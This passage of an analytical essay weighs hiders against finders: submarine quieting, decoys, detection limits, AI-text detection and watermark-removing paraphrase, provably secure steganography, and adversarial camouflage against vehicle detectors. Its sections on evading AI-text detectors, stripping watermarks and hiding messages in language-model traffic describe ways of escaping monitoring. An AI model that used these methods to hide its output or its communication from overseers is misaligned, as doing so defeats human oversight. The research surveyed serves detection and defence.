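Submarine hunting is a real case in which both sides improved for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The Americans laid a network of hydrophones there, called SOSUS. It used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft and other submarines searched the area.

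In the 1980s, according to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in shallow waters near home, where the deep sound channel was no help in detecting them. American ships began towing hydrophone arrays to wherever they needed them, and American intelligence tapped undersea cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said he had known where the Soviet missile submarines were. But by 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted the United States could be sure of finding even China's, which most experts consider noisier than Russia's.

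Quieting has made submarines harder to detect. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, describes how engineers isolate the machinery from the hull and reduce propeller noise. He writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sonar and signal processing. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with one another.

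Navies keep their submarines' noise levels secret, and public estimates of detection range vary widely. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* puts the range of advanced systems anywhere from tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on conditions. But the sonar equation gives the quieting needed for a given reduction in range. To cut the range from 500 kilometres to 5, a submarine must become 40 dB quieter under spherical spreading, or about 20 dB quieter if the sound stays trapped in a channel.

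In passive sonar, improvement on both sides seems to have favoured the hider. Stefanick gives a reason to expect this to last. Signal processing can't in general fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, because of the trade-off between misses and false alarms and because sound in the sea fluctuates. However, the Soviet Union started with loud submarines, and the first decibels are usually the easiest to remove. Each further decibel also shortens the detection range by less. Removing ten decibels can cut the range from 10 kilometres to 3.2, but removing the next ten cuts it only to 1.

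Finders have responded by using more active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. According to pimpale, its range is about 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret, and every pulse reveals where the searcher is. The hider can cover the hull with a coating that absorbs sound. But because the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, a coating that weakens the echo by 10 dB divides the range by only 1.8 under spherical spreading, whereas making the submarine 10 dB quieter divides the range of passive sonar by 3.2.

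In the most recent assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Even pimpale, who argues that an attacker with far better AI could find them, suspects that better processing of sonar data alone would not remove the submarines' advantage.

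Forecasts measured in decades could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up research, as in the scenario that Pruet and colleagues describe. But the information in sonar data limits what any analysis can extract from them, whenever it is done. If the data contain only a little more information than today's software extracts, a superintelligence can gain only a little more from them. Nobody outside the navies knows how much more they contain.

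### Wakes, magnetism and other traces

A finder that can't hear a submarine may instead look for the ways it disturbs the water, warms it and distorts the Earth's magnetic field. According to Pimpale, wakes and heat are among the most promising leads because progress depends mainly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean, and AI could speed up both.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are much more doubtful that a submarine can be found by the waves it raises on the surface. A fast submarine at shallow depth produces waves 0.1 to 0.2 metres high. A radar satellite might detect these in its sharpest mode, but that mode covers so little ocean that the finder would already have to know where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves.

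If that is right, better software won't help detect a slow, deep submarine from its surface waves, because the radar image contains almost no information about the submarine. The argument doesn't cover every trace of heat or turbulence, which could reach the surface in other ways, and a superintelligent finder might learn to use one of these traces. The hider's usual response is to go deeper and slower, which weakens most of them at once.

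A submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so a magnetic sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to reach ten times as far. Quantum magnetometers can already register signals many orders of magnitude smaller than the natural fluctuations in the Earth's field. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be hard to remove enough of this noise, even with arrays of detectors and signal processing. But removing it is a modelling problem, so greater intelligence might help the finder more than a better sensor would. The cube law also limits the hider, because halving the submarine's magnetic signature shortens the detection range by only about a fifth.

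Even a magnetometer that worked at 5 kilometres would leave a vast area to search. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that covering this area continuously would take millions of floating sensors, and that scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones. AI might make the drones much cheaper to build, but it wouldn't reduce the area, although a narrow strait needs far fewer sensors.

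Gravity sensors are even less promising, with an estimated range of a few hundred metres at best. Another possibility is to detect the neutrinos that stream out of every working reactor. No hider can shield against them because they pass through almost everything, but this also makes them hard to detect, and one of the largest detectors contains about 50,000 tonnes of water. According to pimpale, a newer method could eventually make detectors 10,000 times more sensitive, which would let them reach 100 times farther because the stream thins out with the square of distance. He also speculates that quantum effects might improve them much further. If he is right about that, the hider's only defence would be to switch off the reactor or do without one.

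Finders are also building larger sensor networks. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. Combining several kinds of data increases how much analysis can reveal, because a nearly silent submarine may still leave a magnetic trace. The hider has to keep all its traces low at once, and reducing one can increase another.

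### Searching old recordings

The finder can keep its recordings and analyse them again years later with better software, but the hider can't go back and make last year's patrol quieter. The hider therefore has to hide from future analysts as well as present ones, even if the two sides' AI is equally good at any given time.

Discovering a fixed asset, such as a tunnel or a bunker, is as useful late as early, but a recording of a moving asset quickly loses its value. A submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres an hour after being recorded, and within about 155,000 square kilometres after a day. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* calls real-time transmission from deep water "a distant aspiration", so today's underwater drones may have to surface or visit a relay station before they can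 report what they have found, and their data may arrive too late.

Old recordings can still help catch a moving target. They may reveal habits, such as a favourite route or a regular departure day, unless the hider chooses its routes and times at random.

Past recordings can also reveal what a submarine sounds like, because it stays in service for decades and keeps much of its machinery. Suppose the finder has 100 recordings of equal length made near a port, along with satellite pictures that show when the submarine left. By combining them, it can pick out a steady feature about 10 dB fainter than it could find in any one recording. This gives it the long listening time it normally can't get because the submarine moves. It still needs new data to locate the submarine, but it now knows what to listen for, and a known waveform takes much less time to detect.

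The ceiling on analysis helps the hider because it also applies to all future software. If the formula above gives a ceiling of 0.05 for one recording, no later finder can exceed that using the recording alone, provided the hider has the right model of the sea and the recorder. But for 100 such recordings, the ceiling rises to 0.5. A hider that plans for stored data therefore has to be quieter than a single encounter would require.

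The hider can also change its signature so that the old recordings no longer match. But pimpale estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years at best, even if very advanced AI did almost all of the design work. The finder can update its software many times in that period. Replacing a propeller or remounting a pump is quicker, but the hider has to know which sound the finder has learned to recognise.

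## Hiding by imitation

A hider can let the finder make a clear recording of something misleading, whereas quieting leaves almost nothing in the recording. The hider can make the asset look like its background, as when a crew paints a missile launcher to match the surrounding forest. It can build decoys, which are false targets that look like the asset. It can also make the asset look like a decoy, so that a finder who has learned to ignore decoys ignores the asset too.

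Camouflage and decoys both reduce the total variation distance between two distributions of sensor readings. Camouflage makes the readings from a forest with a launcher in it closer to those from an empty forest. With decoys, the hider tries to make the readings from real and false launchers match, and it can change either one. It may be hard to make a plywood model as hot as a large engine, but a crew can let the real engine go cold and cover the launcher with the same painted canvas as the models.

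With the heat sensor described earlier, the total variation distance (TV) between a launcher's readings and a lorry's is 0.2. If the crew cools the exhaust enough to move the launcher's chances of a low, medium or high reading halfway to the lorry's, the distance falls to 0.1. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that when the two sources are equally common, even the best detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time. The error rate is therefore 40% at a distance of 0.2 and 45% at 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

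Decoys also help by sheer number. Suppose a detector flags 95% of real launchers and 5% of decoys. With one decoy per launcher, 95% of the objects it flags are real. With 99 equally convincing decoys per launcher, only about 16% are real, because the detector wrongly flags many more decoys. (Schnell uses the same numbers for essays written by AI.)

If the decoys are perfect, an attacker can only shoot at everything or pick at random. If 20 launchers were hidden among 180 such decoys, an attacker with 100 accurate missiles would destroy about 10 launchers, and its chance of destroying all 20 would be less than one in a million.

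### A limit on every detector

Much of the recent theory of imitation comes from research on detecting text written by AI. The language model is the hider, because its output resembles human writing, and the detector is the finder.

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the user. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of AI texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

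Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The share of AI texts caught can be at most TV higher than the share of human texts flagged. The curve therefore can't rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is the formula's right-hand side.

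With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. No finder, however intelligent, can rank a random pair correctly more than 68% of the time, and even the best possible analysis may do worse. The heat sensor has a distance of 0.2, but its AUROC is only about 0.61. Useful detection often requires a large distance. A detector needs a distance of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones.

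Sadasivan and colleagues expect better language models to write more like people, which would reduce the distance between human and machine text. They compared web text with the output of four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and the estimated distance fell as the models got larger. To make the estimate possible, they sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and kept only the group labels. That discards most of the information, so the true distance is probably much larger and may not have fallen in the same way.

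Imitation can also remove a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that some developers can add to their model's text. In one experiment, another model paraphrased watermarked passages several times, and the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content.

### When more looks help

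A finder doesn't usually have to decide after one look. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the example of a social media account that has posted many messages. If the finder has n independent samples from the same source, the distance for the whole batch is at least

1 − 2exp(−n × TV²/2)

In the heat sensor example, the sensor gives a high reading for 50% of looks at a launcher and 30% of looks at a lorry. The finder can take many looks and guess "launcher" if more than 40% of the readings are high. The chance that either vehicle's readings fall on the wrong side of 40% shrinks exponentially with the number of looks. With TV = 0.2 per look and n = 100 looks, the distance for the batch is at least 0.73, so the best detector is wrong at most 14% of the time, compared with 40% for a single look.

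Better imitation makes detection much slower. At a distance of 0.2 per look, 265 looks guarantee a combined distance of 0.99. If the hider reduces the distance per look to 0.02, the same guarantee takes about 26,500 looks.

Chakraborty and colleagues found large gains in practice too. When they gave a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved with longer texts.

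As Schnell points out, these results don't contradict the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved. That limit still holds for a batch of samples, as long as the distance used is the one for the whole batch. The disagreement is about how quickly that distance grows as the batch gets larger, which depends on whether the samples are independent.

Suppose a vehicle's heat reading depends only on the condition of its engine, which doesn't change all season. If someone looks once a day for 100 days, the last 99 looks repeat the first reading, so the distance stays at 0.2. If the reading depends on that day's load and weather instead, each look adds new evidence, and after 100 days the distance is at least 0.73.

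Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to samples that fall into groups, where the samples within each group are related with a strength from 0 to 1. The finder needs more samples as the relation gets stronger. If all the samples belong to one group and the strength is 1, no number of samples satisfies the theorem's condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

A hider can make the finder's looks dependent on one another by choosing a disguise once and keeping it. If it parks a launcher in the same position with the same side facing a passing satellite, 100 photographs may all show the same painted panel. The hider can also stop the finder from knowing which looks belong together. Suppose 50 launchers and 50 lorries enter a tunnel every night and leave in random order. After 100 days the finder has 10,000 readings, but it can't match one day's vehicles to the next day's. It may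 learn how many of the vehicles are launchers but not which ones.

However, dependence between a launcher's readings can itself be a clue. If the readings of real lorries vary from day to day, a launcher that always gives the same reading will stand out. The hider has to match how lorries' readings vary over time as well as their values at any one moment.

The finder can also choose how and when to look. Schnell contrasts an AI-text detector, which has to work with a finished essay, with an examiner who can ask another question. An examiner who chooses each question after hearing the last answer can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, and sometimes much better. A finder could likewise send a drone to look from a new angle, or look again at dusk, when wood and steel cool at different rates. A more intelligent finder should be better at choosing the observation most likely to expose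 the disguise.

### Training a generator against a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), a paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced the best-known way to automate the contest between a forger and a detector. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into fake images. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and fake images and estimates the chance that each one is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more.

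For any given generator, the best discriminator's output for an image x is

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where the p's are the chances of getting that image from each source. If an image is three times as likely to come from the real source, the output is 0.75. The paper proves that the generator does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The two chances are then equal for every image, the output is always 1/2, and the discriminator can only guess.

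At this ideal equilibrium the hider wins, no matter how capable the finder is. But the proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution, which a hider building decoys from rubber and plywood can't do. The generator also learns from the discriminator's output on every fake, while a military hider rarely sees how its rival's detector responds. If either problem leaves a difference between real and fake, a capable finder can keep exploiting it.

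### Experiments with camouflage

*Evolving optimum camouflage with Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Talas, Fennell and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind from biology. They trained a generator that coloured artificial prey against a discriminator that acted as the predator. The method, called CamoGAN, appeared in a journal in 2020. The patterns concealed the prey better as training went on, and they outperformed two established camouflage techniques. The researchers wanted good patterns and measured those, so they reported a gain for the hider.

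*Strategic Preys Make Acute Predators* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) used joint training to help the finder. Its detectors try to mark every pixel that belongs to a camouflaged animal in a photograph. In one phase, the detector stays fixed while a generator repaints the animal so that the detector will mark nothing. In the next, the generator stays fixed while the detector learns to find the repainted animals. The training set contained 4,040 images. On four sets of test photographs, joint training improved existing detectors and the researchers' own by 1.4% to 2.8%. The study doesn't report whether the generator's animals also became harder for a fresh detector to find.

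The generator helped only when its camouflage was realistic. Without joint training, the detector built by He and colleagues scored 0.747 on one set of test images, on a scale where 1 means it marks exactly the right pixels. Training against the full generator raised this to 0.763. But when the researchers removed the rules that kept the background intact and smoothed the animal's colours and edges, the generator's images had obvious flaws, and the detector's score fell to 0.721, lower than without joint training.

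*Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) describes a simulation in which prey patterns and predator vision both evolve. The simulation can produce both effective camouflage and predators that are good at seeing through it.

Newer work mostly uses diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise. *SeamCam* (2026) scores how easy a camouflaged object is to detect and uses the scores to train an image generator to favor better-hidden objects. Generators trained this way produced more convincing camouflage than those trained in the standard way. A good measure of detectability can also improve detection. In *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage*, Lamdouar (2023) used a similar score to guide a generator, then trained a detector on the generated images. The detector matched or beat the best earlier ones at finding camouflaged animals in video.

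Producing camouflage images is also becoming easier. *Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm* (2026) generates them with an ordinary diffusion model, without further training on camouflage. But many of these systems create a background to suit the object, whereas an army hiding a launcher has to change the launcher or move it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) is closer to this problem because it edits the vehicle to match its surroundings while keeping its shape. It also aims at the errors of particular detectors, which is a different way to hide. Real paint must also work from many angles and in changing light.

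### Who has the better examples

Both sides need examples to learn from. Geist and Blumenthal argue that this favours the hider, who can collect data on its own forces during normal operations, while the finder has to work with "noisy, incomplete, and possibly mendacious data".

A hider building a decoy launcher can measure a real one as often as it likes, from every side and with every sensor it owns. It can then measure the decoy the same way and correct any differences. The finder may have only a few dozen sightings of what it believes were real launchers, and the hider may have staged some of them.

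Suppose the finder has 40 such sightings, but 10 were fakes that the hider kept cold so that they always gave a low reading. The 30 real launchers gave the expected 6 low, 9 medium and 15 high readings. The finder's records show low readings 40% of the time, medium readings 22.5% and high readings 37.5%. Lorries give low and high readings 30% of the time each, so both readings seem more common among launchers, and the finder treats either as a sign of one. This rule catches 70% of real launchers but also flags 60% of lorries. The difference of 10 points is half of what the finder could have had without the fakes.

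Geist and Blumenthal also suggest that a hider could add artificial features to its genuine radio traffic. A finder that learned to recognise fakes by those features would then reject real signals.

One of the finder's replies is to simulate what it hasn't seen. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses generated images to train detectors when real examples are scarce. A superintelligent finder might work out a launcher's heat and radar echo from its size, weight and purpose, without many photographs. But the result He and colleagues got from flawed images is a warning, because a finder with few real examples can't easily check whether its simulation is right.

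The finder can also steal the data. A spy with access to the hider's test range could copy all the measurements used to make the decoys, and a captured launcher would be almost as useful. Either could remove most of the asymmetry at once, at least until the hider changed its equipment.

The finder can instead study what ordinary lorries look like and flag any that look unusual. This requires no examples of launchers, only photographs of ordinary lorries, which are easy to collect by the million. But many ordinary lorries are unusual in some way. If 1% of a million lorries look odd, the finder has 10,000 to investigate. The method also does little to distinguish decoys from real launchers, since a good decoy is unusual in the same way as a real launcher.

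The hider has the largest data advantage when it makes decoys, because it owns the thing it is copying. When it imitates the background instead, it has to study the same forests and lorries as everyone else. In both cases it has to guess which sensors the finder will use. A decoy that passes every test on the hider's own range may fail against a sensor the range doesn't have.

### Getting everything right at once

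The finder can usually counter imitation best by comparing several kinds of evidence. A convincing decoy launcher needs the right shape, heat, radar echo and movement, and the right traffic of fuel trucks and guards around it. If a decoy has an 80% chance of passing each of these five checks and the chances are independent, it passes all five about 33% of the time.

A decoy also has to match the real object in how different sensor readings occur together. Suppose a real launcher spends half its time moving with a hot engine and the other half standing cold. A decoy has a heater and a towing cable that each operate half the time, but on independent timers. Like the launcher, the decoy is hot half the time and moving half the time, so the distance is 0 on a heat sensor or a motion sensor alone. But half the time the decoy is either hot and still or cold and moving, which the real launcher never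 is, so the distance is 0.5 when both sensors are used together.

The hider can fix this mistake by connecting the timers. But five kinds of evidence make ten pairs, and the hider has to make every pair consistent, while the finder needs only one reliable mismatch. Greater intelligence should help the hider plan a consistent fake, though building it still takes fuel, vehicles and people. As the decoy improves, it gets closer to being a complete launcher without a missile, and its cost rises.

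This method is difficult for the finder too, because it has to know that its sensors all observed the same object. Real launchers can also fail the checks, since they break down and their crews do unexpected things. If each of the five checks independently rejects 5% of real launchers, a finder that requires a launcher to pass all five will reject about 23% of real ones.

A hider can exploit this strictness by making the asset look like a decoy. If the finder dismisses anything that fails a single check, the crew of a real launcher can hide it by faking one convincing flaw, such as a visible seam in a canvas cover or an engine that never seems to warm up. The finder can prevent this by treating a failed check as weak evidence, but then it will take more decoys seriously.

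Imitation also works better when fewer kinds of sensors can detect the target. Cameras, heat sensors and radar can all detect a launcher in open country. A finder detects a submarine in deep water mostly by sound, so a decoy that sounds right has fewer other features to imitate.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used decoys on a large scale. In 2022, Ukraine put out wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher. A Ukrainian official said they drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to Army Recognition, citing the Washington Post. An American diplomat said Russia claimed to have destroyed more launchers than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said all 16 were still working. These decoys needed only the right shape, because the Russians relied on drone images.

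Later decoys imitated more properties of the real equipment. Forces News describes portable inflatable models with a heat source inside. Kyiv Post reports on models that drive themselves on small tracks and contain metallic fibres to produce a radar echo. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a report in Forbes, describes decoys ranging from canvas over wooden frames to inflatables that imitate heat and radar signatures.

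Euromaidan Press, citing The Times, reports that Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment. Britain has responded by sending flat-packed decoys that look more lifelike.

Some of the most convincing details in an imitation are signs of human activity. The Modern War Institute describes Ukrainian teams that stay near a false air-defence battery, move its radar and launchers around, and tend to it after a strike as though it were real. It credits such techniques with helping Ukraine's Patriot batteries survive for more than three years. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. It also quotes NATO's guidance that a deception should be credible, consistent and verifiable by the enemy's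 own sensors. A decoy that passes a second sensor's check may be more persuasive than one the enemy can't check.

An Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Operation False Target*, found that Russia hides armed drones from Ukraine's air defence by sending them in swarms with unarmed decoys that look the same on radar. Two sources told the AP that decoys made up more than half of the drones aimed at Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's summary of the investigation. A member of a Ukrainian unit that hunts the drones said his team learns which kind it has hit only after shooting it down.

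A real weapon can also make fakes more useful. In late 2025, observers spotted a Russian Shahed drone carrying an R-60 air-to-air missile, which could threaten the aircraft that hunt it. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses decoy missiles on Shahed drones* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Russia was attaching mock missiles to other Shaheds. Defenders now have to treat any missile they see on a Shahed as possibly real.

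Decoys still work against experienced finders. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) describes a January 2026 strike in which a Russian drone hit a dummy F-16 fighter about 200 kilometres from the front. But much of the evidence comes from officials and manufacturers who want their decoys to seem effective, and nobody publishes how many decoys the other side recognised and ignored. The successes also tend to be against finders who decided in a hurry and used only one or two kinds of sensor, so they don't show how a decoy would fare against a rival that had months to watch it with every sensor it has.

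### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

Steganography is one kind of imitation in which the hider can prove that its fakes will pass as genuine. It hides a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a routine report. A hidden force could use it to answer an order without sending anything that looks like a military signal.

In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn gave a method for hiding a message in ordinary ones, with a proof of security. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender first encrypts the hidden message so that it looks like random bits. To send each bit, the sender picks a random ordinary message of the kind it might have sent anyway and applies a function that depends on the key, which gives a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the bit, it sends the ordinary message. Otherwise it picks another. This takes two tries per bit on average.

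The receiver uses the key to read the hidden bits. Anyone else sees only ordinary messages that seem randomly chosen. If ordinary messages vary enough, a finder that could tell the ones carrying hidden bits from innocent traffic could also break the cryptography. The two are therefore computationally indistinguishable, like the output of a good pseudorandom generator and real coin tosses.

The proof assumes that the sender can draw from exactly the distribution of innocent traffic. If the sender's model is slightly wrong, the errors add up as Chakraborty and colleagues describe. If the distance between the model and the true distribution is only 0.01 per message, the distance over 40,000 independent messages is at least 0.73. A finder that knows the true distribution can exploit this without attacking the cryptography.

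Greater intelligence helps both sides model innocent traffic, but the sender may be able to imitate it perfectly. If the innocent traffic comes from a public language model, the sender can run the same model and match its distribution exactly. The finder then has to steal the key, break the cryptography or block the traffic altogether. Imitation works for a crew that can send its messages over a busy civilian network. A submarine in mid-ocean has no such network, and any transmission from an apparently empty patch of sea is suspicious whatever it contains.

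## Attacks on the finder's recognition models

A finder with millions of satellite and drone pictures needs recognition models, which are programs trained to pick out targets in sensor data. Layton (2021) argues in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* that AI's main near-term military use is to "find and fool". AI excels at finding things in a cluttered background, but an enemy can fool it. One way is to use an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a recognition model misreads it.

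To make one, the hider solves this problem:

choose d to maximise L(f(x + d), y), with every number in d between −r and r

Here x is the sensor reading, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and d is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The limit r keeps the change small.

Suppose a detector measures two features of a vehicle on a scale from 0 to 1, the sharpness of its outline (u) and the greenness of its surface (v). It computes a score of 4u − 3v − 1 and raises the alarm if the score is above 0. A launcher with u = 0.6 and v = 0.3 scores 0.5, which the detector converts into a 62% probability that it is a launcher. If the hider can change each feature by at most 0.1, it does best to blur the outline and add green. The score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the detector raises no alarm. The loss (here the negative logarithm of the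 probability of the right answer) rises from 0.47 to 0.80.

Real images have many more than two features, which helps the hider. Suppose the score depends on 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the hider shifts every value by 0.01 in the worst direction for the detector, the score changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by about 0.01, because most of the shifts would cancel out. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but a hider with a copy of it can calculate the worst direction for every pixel, shift the pixels slightly, and repeat.

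Imitation makes a launcher's readings resemble a lorry's, which lowers the total variation distance and so limits every possible finder. An adversarial example only has to produce readings that one particular detector gets wrong, whether or not they resemble another object's. In the example above, perhaps no other object in the world has an outline of 0.5 and a greenness of 0.4. The total variation distance would then be 1, and an ideal detector would never miss the launcher, but this detector would miss it every time. No theorem guarantees that such mistakes will always exist, so a finder might be able to get rid of them.

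### Painting a vehicle

The hider can't edit the finder's pictures, so it has to paint or print a pattern that works from many angles and in changing light. Researchers usually render the pattern on a computer model of a vehicle under thousands of simulated conditions and adjust it to make a detector perform as badly as possible on average.

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) improved on this method by concentrating on the conditions in which the pattern worked worst. They designed their pattern against YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, and tested it on a car in a driving simulator. The 4,320 test images covered six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera angles from level to directly overhead, and 18 positions around the car. They then put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of it from 20 to 50 centimetres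 away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car.

They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the vehicles with few false alarms. They also tested earlier patterns, including one from 2023 called ACTIVE:

| Detector and setting | No camouflage | ACTIVE (2023) | R-PGA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, simulator | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
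| DINO, simulator | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GLIP, simulator | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| YOLOv3, model car | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The 2026 pattern almost completely defeated YOLOv3 in the simulator, but DINO and GLIP, more advanced models that it wasn't designed against, still found most of the cars. Three years of progress in camouflage changed the simulated YOLOv3 result a lot but the GLIP result very little.

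Light also affects how well the camouflage works. With the 2026 pattern on the model car, the detector's average precision was 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. With the pattern from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), it was 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light, where the camouflage barely worked.

A scale model in a laboratory is much easier to control than a vehicle outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patches on and around real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%. Outdoors, a patch about the size of a large poster on the roof worked better than the strips, cutting confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Adding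 simulated weather to the design process didn't reliably help.

A patch also covers fewer pixels as the camera gets higher. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) assumes pictures in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. A two-metre decal is then about 36 pixels wide, and the camera blurs away any detail smaller than a pixel. At 30 centimetres per pixel, roughly the resolution of the sharpest commercial satellites, the same decal would be only about 7 pixels wide.

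Shrestha and colleagues also compared each patch with a control patch of the same size, which many studies don't do. On the four detectors they tested, the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate, so most of the apparent effect came from having any object on the roof. The pattern worked better against some models that label every pixel of an image. They detected no effect when they photographed printed versions of the decals, but the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test couldn't show whether the simulation was wrong.

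Other evidence is also mixed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches on model aircraft worked for most targets at various angles and distances. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), camouflage on a computer-rendered car reduced average precision by 0.19 to 0.30 at every camera height from 12 to 30 metres. Shrestha and colleagues cite one outdoor study that found patches worked against an overhead detector and another that concluded the threat might be lower than earlier work suggested.

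According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the best attack a designer can achieve depends largely on how accurately the simulator reproduces real scenes. Greater intelligence should therefore help the hider, which could build a much better simulator and check it by flying its own drones over its own vehicles.

The finder can respond by adding a second sensor, since a pattern designed for a colour camera may do nothing to a radar echo. It can also ask a person to look. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on hiding soldiers from drones, notes that people easily notice most adversarial patterns, and it describes clothing designed to deceive both people and detectors. A pattern that must deceive both also has to look natural, which makes it partly an imitation.

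### Whether a better finder outgrows the weakness

The results for DINO and GLIP suggest that better detectors are harder to fool, but both models may have done well only because Lou and colleagues designed the pattern against YOLOv3. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also reduced average precision to 0.06 or less on four older detectors it wasn't designed against. Still, a pattern designed against GLIP might do much more damage.

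In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether larger models trained on more data become robust to attack. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of things, such as ships and horses. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Good models classify nearly all the unaltered images correctly, but under this attack the best published result was 71%.

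The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. The defender chooses the model's parameters to make the loss as small as possible after the attacker has made it as large as possible. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes in this way, and the best of them reached 74% under attack. They then fitted a formula to the results, which for perfect training images is

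loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 calculations, several hundred million times as many as they used for their best model.

To see whether people do any better, three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

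When a model is hard enough to fool, an attacker sometimes succeeds only by changing what the picture really shows. If the finder is looking for launchers, the hider would have to go back to imitation and make a launcher look like a lorry to everyone. But in 2024 the models were far from that point. With the 727 unclear images removed, people scored about 96% and the best model 79%.

The forecast is less certain than the measurements because it extrapolates from one small set of images over a very large range of computing power and assumes that training methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed, and a superintelligence might find such algorithms.

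### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

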